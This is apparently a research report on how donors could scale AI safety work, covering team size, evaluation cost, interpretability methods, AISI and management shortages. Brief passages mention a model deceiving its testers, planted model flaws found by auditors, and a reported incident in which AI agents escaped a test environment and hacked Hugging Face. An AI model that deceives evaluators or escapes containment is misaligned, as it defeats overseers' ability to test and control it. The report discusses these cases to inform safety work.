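Wu and colleagues collected data on more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They could calculate the index for 24.2 million papers, 2.5 million patents and 26,900 software projects. For software, they treated copying a project's code as a citation. They then ranked everything by score.

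As teams grew from one member to 50, their average disruptiveness rank fell by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. A comparison among papers with ten authors or fewer is more useful, since they make up 98% of all papers. Of single-author papers, 8.6% were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. But ten-author papers were 50% more likely than average to be among the most cited 5%.

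Percentiles can make tiny differences look large, because most papers score very close to zero. Review articles in the study averaged −0.0009, at about the 46th percentile, while the research they reviewed averaged 0.0008, at about the 77th. A difference of 0.0017 on a scale two units long therefore corresponded to about 31 percentile points.

Wu and colleagues checked whether something other than team size explained the pattern. They controlled for year, field and individual scientist, separated reviews from original research, and removed self-citations. Much of the effect remained when they compared each scientist's small-team papers with that scientist's large-team papers. In their earlier draft, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), they reported that nearly two-thirds of it remained.

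The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science. Researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, but the study's database covered only journals. The original evidence is therefore weakest in the fields closest to AI safety, whose researchers also publish mostly at conferences or online.

### Why small teams might be more disruptive

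Team size may affect discovery through the way teams search past work. Small teams cited older and less popular papers than large teams, which usually built on recent successes. The 5% of papers that cited the oldest work included 7.2% of single-author papers and 1.6% of ten-author papers. Other scientists were also slower to notice the small teams' results, perhaps because fewer people were already working on the same questions.

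Risk is another reason that team size affects the kind of discovery a team makes. A large team needs a steady supply of money and results, so a failure harms it more. A small team has less to lose and can't easily beat a large one at improving an established method, so it has more reason to try something new.

Large groups may also find it harder to agree on an unusual idea. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people in groups produced fewer ideas and tended to neutralize each other's views. James Evans, who co-wrote the study, told Physics World that clashes in large teams push members towards what they already have in common.

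These findings don't show that making a team smaller would make its work more disruptive, because nobody assigned scientists to teams at random. Comparing the same scientist's work on teams of different sizes removes differences in talent, but a physicist might write up a speculative theory alone and join 20 colleagues to run an experiment. The choice of project would then explain both the team's size and its disruption score. Countries and universities that prefer small teams may also be more tolerant of risky research.

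### Longer reference lists and missing ones

The main technical objection is that the index depends on how many references a paper has. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts*, found that the average paper in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. The more references a paper has, the more later papers can add to c. If the paper in the example above had one more reference, and 900 other papers cited that reference, c would rise from 20 to 920 and D would fall from 0.4 to 0.04, even though the paper would be no less original.

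Petersen and colleagues tested this on the journal *PNAS*, which published some articles in a longer, online-only format. The longer articles averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the others, and their scores were slightly closer to zero. The extra references explained nearly all of the difference in scores.

Large teams cite more references, and both teams and reference lists have grown over time. A comparison that ignores references will therefore tend to make large teams look less disruptive. When Petersen and colleagues controlled for references and citations in 7.8 million articles, the relationship between team size and disruption turned slightly positive. The difference between teams of 2 and 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, which they regarded as noise.

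They also criticized a comparison that other scholars had used to illustrate the index. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, with two authors and six references, scores 0.96. The Human Genome Project's 2001 paper, with over 200 authors and 452 references, scores −0.017, in the bottom 6%. The two papers come from such different periods that the gap between their scores is weak evidence about the effect of team size, though the genome paper may well have developed existing ideas.

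Missing data causes a different error. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, b and c are both zero, so any citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. According to Petersen and colleagues, *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst and colleagues, 2024) showed that such papers are concentrated in the early years of the data. Holst and colleagues were disputing the claim that science has become less disruptive over time, but the same error could affect the results on team size because older papers have fewer authors.

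### The replies and the 2025 tests

Lingfei Wu, the first author of the 2019 study, has co-written two replies to the critics. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), Lin, Li and Wu pointed out that Petersen and colleagues counted citations for only five years after publication. Small teams' work takes longer to attract attention, so a short period could hide its influence. Lin and colleagues found the same positive relationship between team size and disruption with a five-year period, but a negative one when they counted citations for ten years or more.

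Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to find out which analytical choices caused the disagreement. They ran 320 versions of the analysis on the same papers, varying the definition of the index, the citation period and the controls. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 versions (69%) and significantly more disruptive in 38.

Leibel and Bornmann then kept the 60 versions they considered best justified. These compared each author with themselves, controlled for citations and used a period of at least ten years. In 58 of them, larger teams were significantly less disruptive. Missing references cannot easily explain this, because the sample included only papers with all their references in the database. This rule left about 108,000 papers, four-fifths of them in biology and medicine.

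The effect was very small. On average, a team of seven scored 5% of a standard deviation lower than a team of two, while the gap between the median author and one at the 90th percentile was 30% of a standard deviation. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that small and large teams contribute about equally to both kinds of work. A donor would probably gain more by choosing people carefully than by limiting the size of their teams.

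### The dispute of October 2026

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) argue that the original finding has the wrong sign. They randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until papers of every team size had about the same distribution of reference counts as single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size, even when they counted citations for 30 years, so a short citation period cannot explain their result.

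The deletions may have overcorrected. When a reference is deleted, a later work that cites both it and the paper can move from b to a, which raises the paper's score. Large teams lost the most references, so their scores could rise the most. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references changes more than their number and do not claim to have found a cause.

They therefore also built a new index, which calculates D against one reference at a time and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested it on six lists of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize winners. The new index ranked a random paper from these lists above a random ordinary paper 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the list. The old one did so 26% to 79% of the time, and was worse than chance on two of the lists.

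Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month with *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), arguing that the new index detects important papers but can't distinguish those that disrupt science from those that develop it. In their data, the Bose–Einstein paper, which followed another team's success by a few months, scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 score negative on the old index, and all but one of these score positive on the new one.

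This is because the new index counts each obscure reference as much as the paper's most important predecessor. Most papers have a few famous references and many obscure ones, and the obscure ones almost always give high scores. Suppose a paper has 100 citations and one of its references has only ten. Even if all ten works citing that reference also cite the paper, a = 90, b = 10 and c = 0, so the score against that reference is 0.8.

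This is a serious problem for the new index, but it does not fully confirm the old finding. Among papers with the same number of references, Lin and colleagues found that larger teams were more likely than single authors to be in the most strongly developing 5%. They did not report the same test for the most disruptive 5%, so large teams could be overrepresented at both extremes. Lin and colleagues also found no consistent trend in the old index as papers gain references, whereas Huang and Xie found that it falls steeply up to about 30 references.

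Both October papers are preprints, and other scholars have had little time to check them. For now, Leibel and Bornmann's estimate seems the most useful for a donor, though it assumes the old index measures what it is supposed to. The estimated effect is small and its sign depends on the method, so it is a poor reason to choose one team size over another.

### Flat and hierarchical teams

How a team divides authority may matter as well as its size. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used scientists' own reports of who did what on each paper to calculate the ratio of people in leading roles, such as directing the research, to team size. A team of ten with two leaders has a ratio of 0.2 and counts as "tall", while one with six leaders has a ratio of 0.6 and is much flatter.

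Xu and colleagues used 89,575 reports by team members of their own research activity to compare tall (hierarchical) teams with flat ones. They found that tall teams produced less novel work and more often developed existing ideas. Tall teams' work received more citations at first but had less influence in the long run. These teams also made their leaders more productive and everyone else less so. The same person in a team of the same size was more likely to do disruptive work if the team was flat.

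Xu and colleagues say the causes are unclear. A project with an obvious plan may need only one leader, and the plan would then explain both the hierarchy and the lack of surprises. Their results on disruption may also share some of the problems of the team-size findings, because they too depend on citation patterns. But a large laboratory can easily act on the idea by letting more people direct their own projects.

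### Author teams and institutions

Even if small teams are more disruptive, small institutions may not be, because an institution's size does not determine the size of its teams. A university with 10,000 researchers can publish single-author papers, and an institute with 30 can join a project with 300 authors. A large institute can also house many small teams, as Janelia did when it kept its laboratories to fewer than five people on average.

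A large institute may be a good place for small teams. A team of three that wants to test an idea on a large AI model could need thousands of chips and several engineers to run them. The institute can share both among dozens of teams, while three people on their own would have to raise the money for them first.

The institute risks managing its small teams as though they were parts of a large one. Wu and colleagues looked at 477,702 papers that acknowledged money from major government agencies, and found that those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams. They suggest that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, applicants may write what reviewers want, or teams may feel bound to the plan that won the grant. An institute that makes each group defend a detailed three-year plan could have the same effect.

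In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans advises funders to "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" and back many small, largely disconnected efforts. Groups in one institute are not very disconnected if one director chooses them all. A donor could reduce this problem by letting several people each pick some of the groups, or by splitting the money between two or three institutes.

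Some work, such as the Allen Institute's mouse atlas, needs a large team regardless of its score on the index. Large datasets can also help small teams do original work later, because a single scientist can use an atlas that took a hundred people to make.

### Which safety problems need which team

None of these studies looks at AI safety separately, so the table relies on judgement. The team sizes are rough guesses.

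| Safety problem | Likely team | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defining deception well enough to test for it | 1 to 5 | Researchers disagree about the concept, and trying another definition is cheap |
| Inventing a new way to interpret a model's internal values | 1 to 5 | One person can try an idea on a small open-weight model |
| Showing that a popular safety test measures the wrong thing | 1 to 5 | It depends on noticing a flaw that the test's developers missed |
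| Making 100 models with known, planted aims | 10 to 30 | Every model needs the same training records and checks |
| Running the same tests on every major new model | 30 or more | The work is continuous, and results must be comparable |
| Translating 100 million lines of code into Rust | 40 or more | One checking system has to serve hundreds of libraries |

Many problems will move down the table as people understand them better. Hiring the larger team before then would risk scaling up around the wrong concepts, the mistake Henry Lee warned about.

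AI agents could soon make headcount a poor guide to how much work a team can do. Sumner's use of many copies of Claude to translate Bun is an early example. The 2019 study's data end in 2014, before anyone could work this way. If agents take over more of the engineering, a team of three may be able to build a large dataset while keeping whatever advantages a small team has in choosing what to put in it.

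## Large laboratories for interpretability and evaluation

Evaluation suits a large laboratory because testing every major new AI model in the same way is steady work for a big team. The case for a large interpretability laboratory is harder to make because researchers disagree about which methods work, though they could also use more staff and computing power.

### The cost of timing long tasks

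METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests how much AI models can do without human help, measures models by the length of task they can handle, based on how long the task would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. For example, a model that usually completes one-hour tasks, completes about half of two-hour tasks and usually fails four-hour tasks has a horizon of about two hours.

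*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) got its human times by timing skilled people who knew the field but were new to the task. Timing someone on a ten-minute task is quick, but a 40-hour task takes each person a full work week. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take eight hours or more. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. According to a May 2026 article in The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer.

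With so few long tasks, the results for the best models are imprecise. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The interval was even wider when METR had only 14 long tasks. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the two versions, and METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs.

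A better collection might have 200 tasks of 40 hours each. If three experts did each task at an assumed $150 an hour, timing them would cost

200 × 40 × 3 × $150 = $3.6 million.

That pays for 24,000 hours of work, or about 13 person-years. Designing and checking the tasks would cost extra, and the checking is important. METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed another 53, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could get a good score without doing the work. Even if this work quadrupled the bill, the total would be about $14 million, less than half of Coefficient's grant to Redwood.

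A donor could therefore buy a much better collection without building a large laboratory, but keeping it useful would be harder. METR estimated in January that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, an almost sevenfold increase each year. At that rate, the tasks would have to grow from 40 hours to about 276 after one year and 1,900 after two, and timing 200 of them would cost $25 million and $171 million respectively. A 1,900-hour task would also take an expert about a year, during which the models' time horizons would grow almost sevenfold again.

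A laboratory can't keep up for long by spending more on the same method. It would have to either time people on only a few very long tasks or find a measure that doesn't depend on how long people take. Both options would require good ideas more than a large staff.

A large budget is more useful for running the tests. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests may understate how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that fails to break into a network with a small computing budget may succeed with a large one. A laboratory that can afford only the small budget could therefore report that a dangerous model is safe.

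### Amodei's case for interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the best-known case for a much larger interpretability effort. He argues that testing behaviour is not enough, because a model that has learned to deceive people may also deceive its testers. He wants something like a brain scan that would show whether a model tends to lie or seek power.

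Some of this work should benefit from scale. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million "features", or internal patterns that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts, in which case they had found 3% at most. They also traced a small number of circuits, the steps by which features combine to produce an answer. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate the one for Austin. The researchers found these circuits by hand, but Amodei expects a model to contain millions. A large engineering team could build software to find them automatically.

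His other argument is about time. He was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most problems in a model by 2027.

Amodei's essay supports spending more on interpretability, but it doesn't call for one big laboratory. He wants more people to work on interpretability in companies, universities and non-profits, and says that many parts of the research don't need much computing power. He also hopes that interpretability will give Anthropic a commercial advantage.

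### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Anthropic found its 30 million features with sparse autoencoders. At any moment, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The model spreads each concept across many of them, so most of the numbers mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of items from a much larger dictionary:

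x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list, each d is an item in the dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that item is present. The autoencoder learns to reproduce x while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. To work out what an item represents, researchers then look at which texts activate it.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoders helped detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with tricks that were not in the training examples. They compared autoencoders with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns a weight for each number in the model's internal activations and adds up the weighted numbers. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector that used one item from the autoencoder's dictionary could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20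 items could, but did clearly worse than the probe on new tricks. Retraining the autoencoder on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the whole field had over-invested in them. Poor results elsewhere also influenced them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used simpler methods to match the apparent benefits of autoencoders in several tasks. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

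Autoencoders may still be useful because they might reveal something nobody thought to look for, whereas a linear probe can find only what someone has labelled in advance. Using autoencoders, Smith and colleagues found that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, so a detector could have told them apart without detecting harm. Amodei also describes an exercise where one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with help from interpretability tools.

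Google DeepMind could simply move its researchers to other projects. A new laboratory that had raised $500 million in 2024 to catalogue every feature of a frontier model would have found it much harder to change course, because its leaders would have built their careers on autoencoders and its donors would have expected the catalogue.

A large interpretability laboratory should therefore start with several methods. If five methods each have an independent 20% chance of working, a laboratory that tries all five has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance that at least one will work, compared with 20% if it picks one. This assumes that a fifth of the budget is enough to test each method properly and that the methods won't all fail for the same reason. They might, because several may depend on finding a set of "true concepts" in models, and Smith and colleagues are unsure whether such a set exists.

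### How AISI grew

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best evidence that an evaluation laboratory can grow quickly. Prime minister Rishi Sunak announced it in November 2023. In 2026 it reported having more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year (about $88 million), and priority access to government supercomputers. DSIT, the science department it belonged to, credited it with testing more than 30 advanced models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, reports that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the government promised AISI another £120 million in the October 2026 Budget.

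Donors could match AISI's budget but not its government connections. AISI had the prime minister's support from the start, and it works with Britain's national security agencies, which helps it judge whether a model's advice on weapons is dangerous. But being part of a government does not guarantee rapid growth. The American equivalent gets only about $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

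Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year at AISI, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Some described the job to the New York Times as a government "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't plan to stay long. Nobody seems to have published turnover figures. If technical staff stay two years on average and take six months to learn the job, AISI must replace half of them each year, and a quarter are still learning at any time. That may be tolerable for testing, where new people bring recent knowledge from the companies, but it would disrupt a five-year research project.

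In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, former AISI adviser Peter Wallich described problems besides pay: rigid promotion rules frustrate people, and security clearance can exclude experts who haven't lived in Britain for long. He also said AISI had tested a faster hiring process that kept the usual interview standards. A non-profit would avoid most of these rules but would find it harder to work with classified information.

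Governments can also reorganize their laboratories at short notice. In July 2026 a new British government abolished DSIT and moved AISI to the centre of government. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned in Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that such changes take 12 months, or three generations of frontier models. AISI had an interim director in May, and by the end of November two new directors had signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The October funding suggests AISI kept its political support throughout.

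### Growth outside government

FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022, is using private and public grants to expand. It raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025 and planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It is also starting a policy team and fellowships for at least 20 people a year. Even after doubling, FAR.AI would have less than a third as many technical staff as AISI.

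The other independent groups are also young. METR became a separate organization in 2023. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, started in London the same year. Transluce, a non-profit that builds public tools for examining AI systems, launched in 2024.

Goodfire is a company that aims to sell interpretability tools. In April 2025, it announced that it had raised $50 million from investors, including Anthropic. Venture capital allows an interpretability laboratory to grow without using donors' money, and paying customers will quickly notice if its tools don't work. But customers want to fix their own models, and few will pay for evidence that the most advanced models are unsafe, so donors would still have to fund that work.

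### Access to unreleased models

An evaluator has the most influence before a company releases a model, when the company can still fix problems or delay the launch. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand access to models at this stage, so it relies on the companies' goodwill.

That goodwill seemed secure in April 2026. Anthropic let AISI test its Mythos model, which it had decided not to release to the public because the model could find security flaws. No other government body outside the United States received access. By September, Anthropic said that nobody outside the United States had access to the next version, Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials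 had tested them. On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he admitted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI is the best-funded organization of its kind, but its size did not protect it. A privately funded laboratory would have even less political power, although one based in the United States might avoid this problem.

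Outside laboratories also depend on developers' staff for information. METR investigated an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, who had been METR's main technical contact during the investigation, said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing the researchers for raising safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Whichever account is right, employees at AI companies may now tell outside investigators less.

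Evaluators can learn a lot from a model's answers to test tasks, but interpretability researchers need to see its internal numerical values, which companies guard closely. AISI's researchers also don't receive details of how companies train their leading models. A laboratory could develop its methods on open-weight models, as Smith and colleagues did, or train its own models at much greater cost, but it wouldn't learn from either approach whether a particular company's unreleased model is safe.

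Before hiring hundreds of evaluators, a donor should get written agreements from at least two developers. The agreements should specify how long before release the laboratory will receive each model, what its staff can examine, and whether it can publish unfavourable results without permission. Donors whose fortunes come from OpenAI or Anthropic may be unusually well placed to ask for such agreements.

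### One laboratory or six

A donor with $300 million a year could fund one large laboratory or six smaller ones at $50 million each. One argument for the large laboratory is that everyone would use the same tools, but separate organizations can share tools too. METR built its own testing software in 2023 and later moved to Inspect, which AISI had released for anyone to use.

METR's move also revealed a risk of standardizing. When METR ran five models on the same tasks with both programs, two scored significantly higher with the old one, though the effect on the time horizons was small. If every laboratory used a program that brought out less of a model's ability, they would all underestimate the model and have no results from a different program to help them notice the mistake.

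Test tasks are harder to share than software. If a laboratory publishes its tasks, developers may train models on them, by accident or on purpose, so as few people as possible should see the answers. One organization could keep a private collection of tasks and run the tests for everyone else. This is the strongest argument for centralizing evaluation, and the work would use only a small part of the $300 million.

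A large laboratory might also get better terms from developers. If there were six smaller laboratories instead, a company could give early access to whichever was least critical. The six could prevent this by negotiating together and refusing to work with a company that excluded any of them. They would also be safer if some were in different countries. With only one laboratory, a single refusal could end independent testing of a company's models.

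Smaller laboratories are more likely to try different methods, and AISI itself uses outside groups for this. Its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and chose 60 projects in fields from mathematics to economics, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The programme has £27 million in total, about five months of AISI's own budget. This averages at most £450,000 per project, enough for a few people to test an idea but not enough to run a large computing cluster. OpenAI provides a fifth of the money, which is another reason to have more than one funder.

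If every laboratory has a 15% chance of failing within five years, a donor will lose 15% of the capacity on average, whether the money funds one laboratory or six. The chance of losing all of it is 15% with one laboratory, but about one in 90,000 with six if their failures are independent. In practice they would not be independent, because six laboratories that depend on one donor's Anthropic shares could all run short of money in the same month.

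## Hiring and research management as the limit on growth

Money produces research only when capable people direct the work, whether a donor funds one large laboratory or six smaller ones. AI safety has few research managers, who choose problems for other researchers, notice when an experiment has gone wrong, decide whom to hire and stop work that is going nowhere.

### Sixty managers for 300 researchers

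Suppose each manager supervises six people. A laboratory with 300 researchers needs 50 first-line managers, nine people to manage them, two more above those, and a director, or 62 managers in all. If each manager has s reports, the layers add up to roughly

1/s + 1/s² + 1/s³ + … = 1/(s − 1)

managers per researcher. With six reports each, that is one manager for every five researchers.

The number of pairs of researchers who might need to talk grows faster than headcount. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a laboratory that grows from 20 researchers to 300 has 15 times as many researchers but about 236 times as many pairs.

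| Researchers | Managers, at six reports each | Possible pairs of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 190 |
| 100 | 21 | 4,950 |
| 300 | 62 | 44,850 |
| 1,000 | 201 | 499,500 |

Most pairs of researchers never need to speak to each other. If the 300 researchers work in 50 groups of six, only 750 pairs are in the same group. But then the managers have to pass information between groups, or one group may spend months on something another has already tried.

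The field does not have 60 managers to spare. If McAleese's 600 technical researchers include their managers, and each manager oversees six people, about 100 of the 600 are managers. A 300-person laboratory that recruited its 60 managers only from within AI safety would take more than half of those 100.

Ransohoff compared $50 billion a year with the combined budgets of 333 Arc Institutes. She thinks American charities as a whole could probably absorb that much, but AI safety is a far smaller field. A tenth of her lower estimate would be $3.7 billion a year, enough to pay for about 25 Arcs. With 300 researchers each, they would need 7,500 researchers and about 1,500 managers.

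### What employers say they lack

MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 31 people in the field in early 2024. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024) used the interviews to sort researchers into three types. Connectors come up with new research directions, iterators run experiments quickly, and amplifiers manage people and projects. Organizations with fewer than ten staff mostly wanted iterators. They began to need amplifiers badly at around 20 staff.

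Anthropic's interpretability team had the same problem, despite the company's money. A member of the team replied to MATS by quoting the team's April 2024 update, in which the team called managers its most important hire and said it expected management capacity to limit its growth. In the same discussion, someone from MATS estimated that each manager allows a team to add 5 to 10 iterators. On that estimate, a 300-person laboratory would need between 33 and 75 managers.

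In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found many talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them, even at well-funded organizations. Employers who can't spare anyone to train a recruit therefore look for people who need almost no supervision. They rely heavily on references from researchers they trust, which makes it hard for candidates without those connections to get hired.

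BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a similar shortage of people who can lead work independently. A larger survey, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), fits this pattern less closely. The 38 leaders surveyed found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. A chief of staff helps run an organization but doesn't usually direct its research. The surveys agree that experienced organizers are scarce, but the evidence about research managers in particular comes mainly from MATS.

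MATS has an interest in showing that the field needs more training, and it calls its latest findings a synthesis of impressions. Neither MATS nor Barnes reports how long management jobs stay open or how many candidates turn them down. Those figures would be better evidence of a shortage.

Surveys of existing organizations are also a poor way to measure the need for founders. In 2024 few organizations wanted connectors, because most small ones had grown around a connector who already led them. One reader compared asking these organizations how many connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. By late 2025, most of the technical organizations MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years.

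Scientists who can design a research programme may still find it hard to run one. Marblestone and Gamick found that some FRO founders struggled to manage teams that grew and changed quickly, and note that graduate schools rarely teach scientists to run large projects. Those founders had 10 to 30 staff. A director of 300 researchers would have to manage other managers, which is a different job.

### Grantmakers

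Grantmakers are also in short supply. The Counterfactual estimates that the whole field has roughly 30 to 60. Each of Coefficient's three technical safety investigators moved $47 million in 2025, or about $26,000 an hour for someone working 1,800 hours a year. Giving away $3.7 billion in a year at that rate would take 79 investigators.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors, gives estimates for 2026. The last column shows expected giving per staff member working on AI safety, including staff who don't assess grants.

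| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Staff | Giving per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $350 million | 13 | $27 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $100 million | 8 | $13 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | 8 | $4 million |

The Coefficient figure looks too high, because AI safety would then receive nearly all of Coefficient's giving outside global health. But even if Coefficient only gives $400 million again, the digest's estimate for 2025, the listed funders would together give about $1.2 billion, minus some double counting. The field's funding in 2026 may therefore be well above the few hundred million dollars in older tallies.

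Two people at the OpenAI Foundation cannot examine hundreds of small proposals totaling $250 million, so they have a strong reason to make a few large grants. But research managers, who are also scarce, then have to choose among the projects inside each large laboratory.

### Coaching, recruits from industry and training

Executive coaching is the cheapest remedy. A coach who charged $50,000 a year (a guess) would use less than 1% of a typical FRO's $7 million yearly budget. Marblestone and Gamick recommend coaches from experience but don't report how much they help. A coach could plausibly get a hesitant founder to make decisions sooner, but a 300-person laboratory would still need to find its other 61 managers.

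Managers from industry could fill more of those jobs. According to MATS's 2024 interviews, people with management skills are plentiful outside AI safety, and organizations often hire them successfully even if they know little about the field. But too few were entering the field to meet demand. A commenter on *AI safety is maturing*, a forum post about recruitment, thinks the field is partly to blame for ignoring the experience of research and development teams in established industries and writing poor job descriptions.

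Employers may also be asking for too much in one person. Anthropic's interpretability team wanted someone who had worked in research or engineering, had managed people and was enthusiastic about its research. Google DeepMind splits the job between people managers and research leads. A people manager from a chip company could handle hiring, pay and disputes without knowing much about AI deception, but it is harder to let a newcomer decide whether to stop an experiment on deception. Splitting the job would reduce the number of scarce experts a laboratory needs, but each team would still need access to one.

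Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that training amplifiers would be an easy gain for the field. Most existing programs train researchers instead. One forum contributor who reviewed the field's hiring posts in April 2026 expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships that year. If 2,000 of them found jobs in AI safety, they would need over 300 first-line managers. Expanding the fellowships without also training managers could therefore make the shortage worse.

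Training managers takes time because they learn mostly by working under good ones. If a laboratory starts with ten managers and the number doubles every two years as each trains another, it will have 60 after a little over five years. If the first large gift arrives in mid-2027, the laboratory would reach 60 in the second half of 2032. Hiring 20 more managers from industry at the start would cut the wait to two years, if they learned the field quickly enough to train others.

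To find people faster, some of MATS's interviewees wanted four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates as longer fellowships. Others said even three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Short trials might suit engineers, but a future research lead probably needs a longer one. Employers also wanted mentors to rate fellows in a standard way, because nearly all ordinary academic references are positive.

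### Founder incubators

An incubator helps people start organizations by introducing them to co-founders, advisers and donors. The incubator Catalyze ran a pilot programme in London in the winter of 2024–25 and presented 11 young organizations. One of them, TamperSec, was building a secure box for AI hardware. The box would erase a secret key if it detected tampering. This is similar to the hardware governance project that the British founder residency considered for an FRO.

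Catalyze's groups were tiny. Nine of them gave funding targets, the highest of which add up to about $5.3 million. If AI safety received $3.7 billion a year, that would be roughly half a day's funding. Several groups had only one founder, and Lyra Research wanted just $100,000 to automate safety research.

Eleven attempts to start an organization through an incubator, for a few million dollars, would still be a bargain if one of them became an organization like Redwood. Some received initial funding, but that shows only that donors liked their plans. Over several years, some founders may learn to manage a growing staff, but an incubator will not quickly produce a director for a 300-person laboratory.

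### Very high pay

The Counterfactual says that most senior machine-learning researchers at AI companies make $500,000 to $1 million a year, and proposes matching this pay to draw them into safety work. A laboratory that hired 60 managers at $1 million each would spend $60 million a year on them, a fifth of a $300 million budget.

Paying good managers far more than most non-profits do could be worth it. The MATS commenter who estimated that a manager makes room for 5 to 10 hires also made a rough guess that a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees, if the organization could not have hired those people otherwise. An FRO spends about $350,000 per person-year, so a manager would be worth roughly $0.9 million to $1.75 million a year.

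The LessWrong contributor who listed fallback uses for safety money went much further. In the most optimistic case, donors might hire 50 extremely talented people at $100 million a year each, matching offers that Meta has made, and another 200 more junior people at $10 million each:

50 × $100 million + 200 × $10 million = $7 billion a year.

The shortage of managers limits even this plan. The contributor stopped at 200 junior people because there would be nobody to manage more. If each manager had six direct reports, 250 recruits would need about 50 managers, unless many recruits were good managers themselves.

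The $7 billion would also pay for 20,000 person-years at an FRO's average cost. Paying one person $100 million would be a better use of the money only if that person did more good than 286 average employees. A few people might, if they invented a method that made all later safety research easier, but a donor could not easily identify them beforehand.

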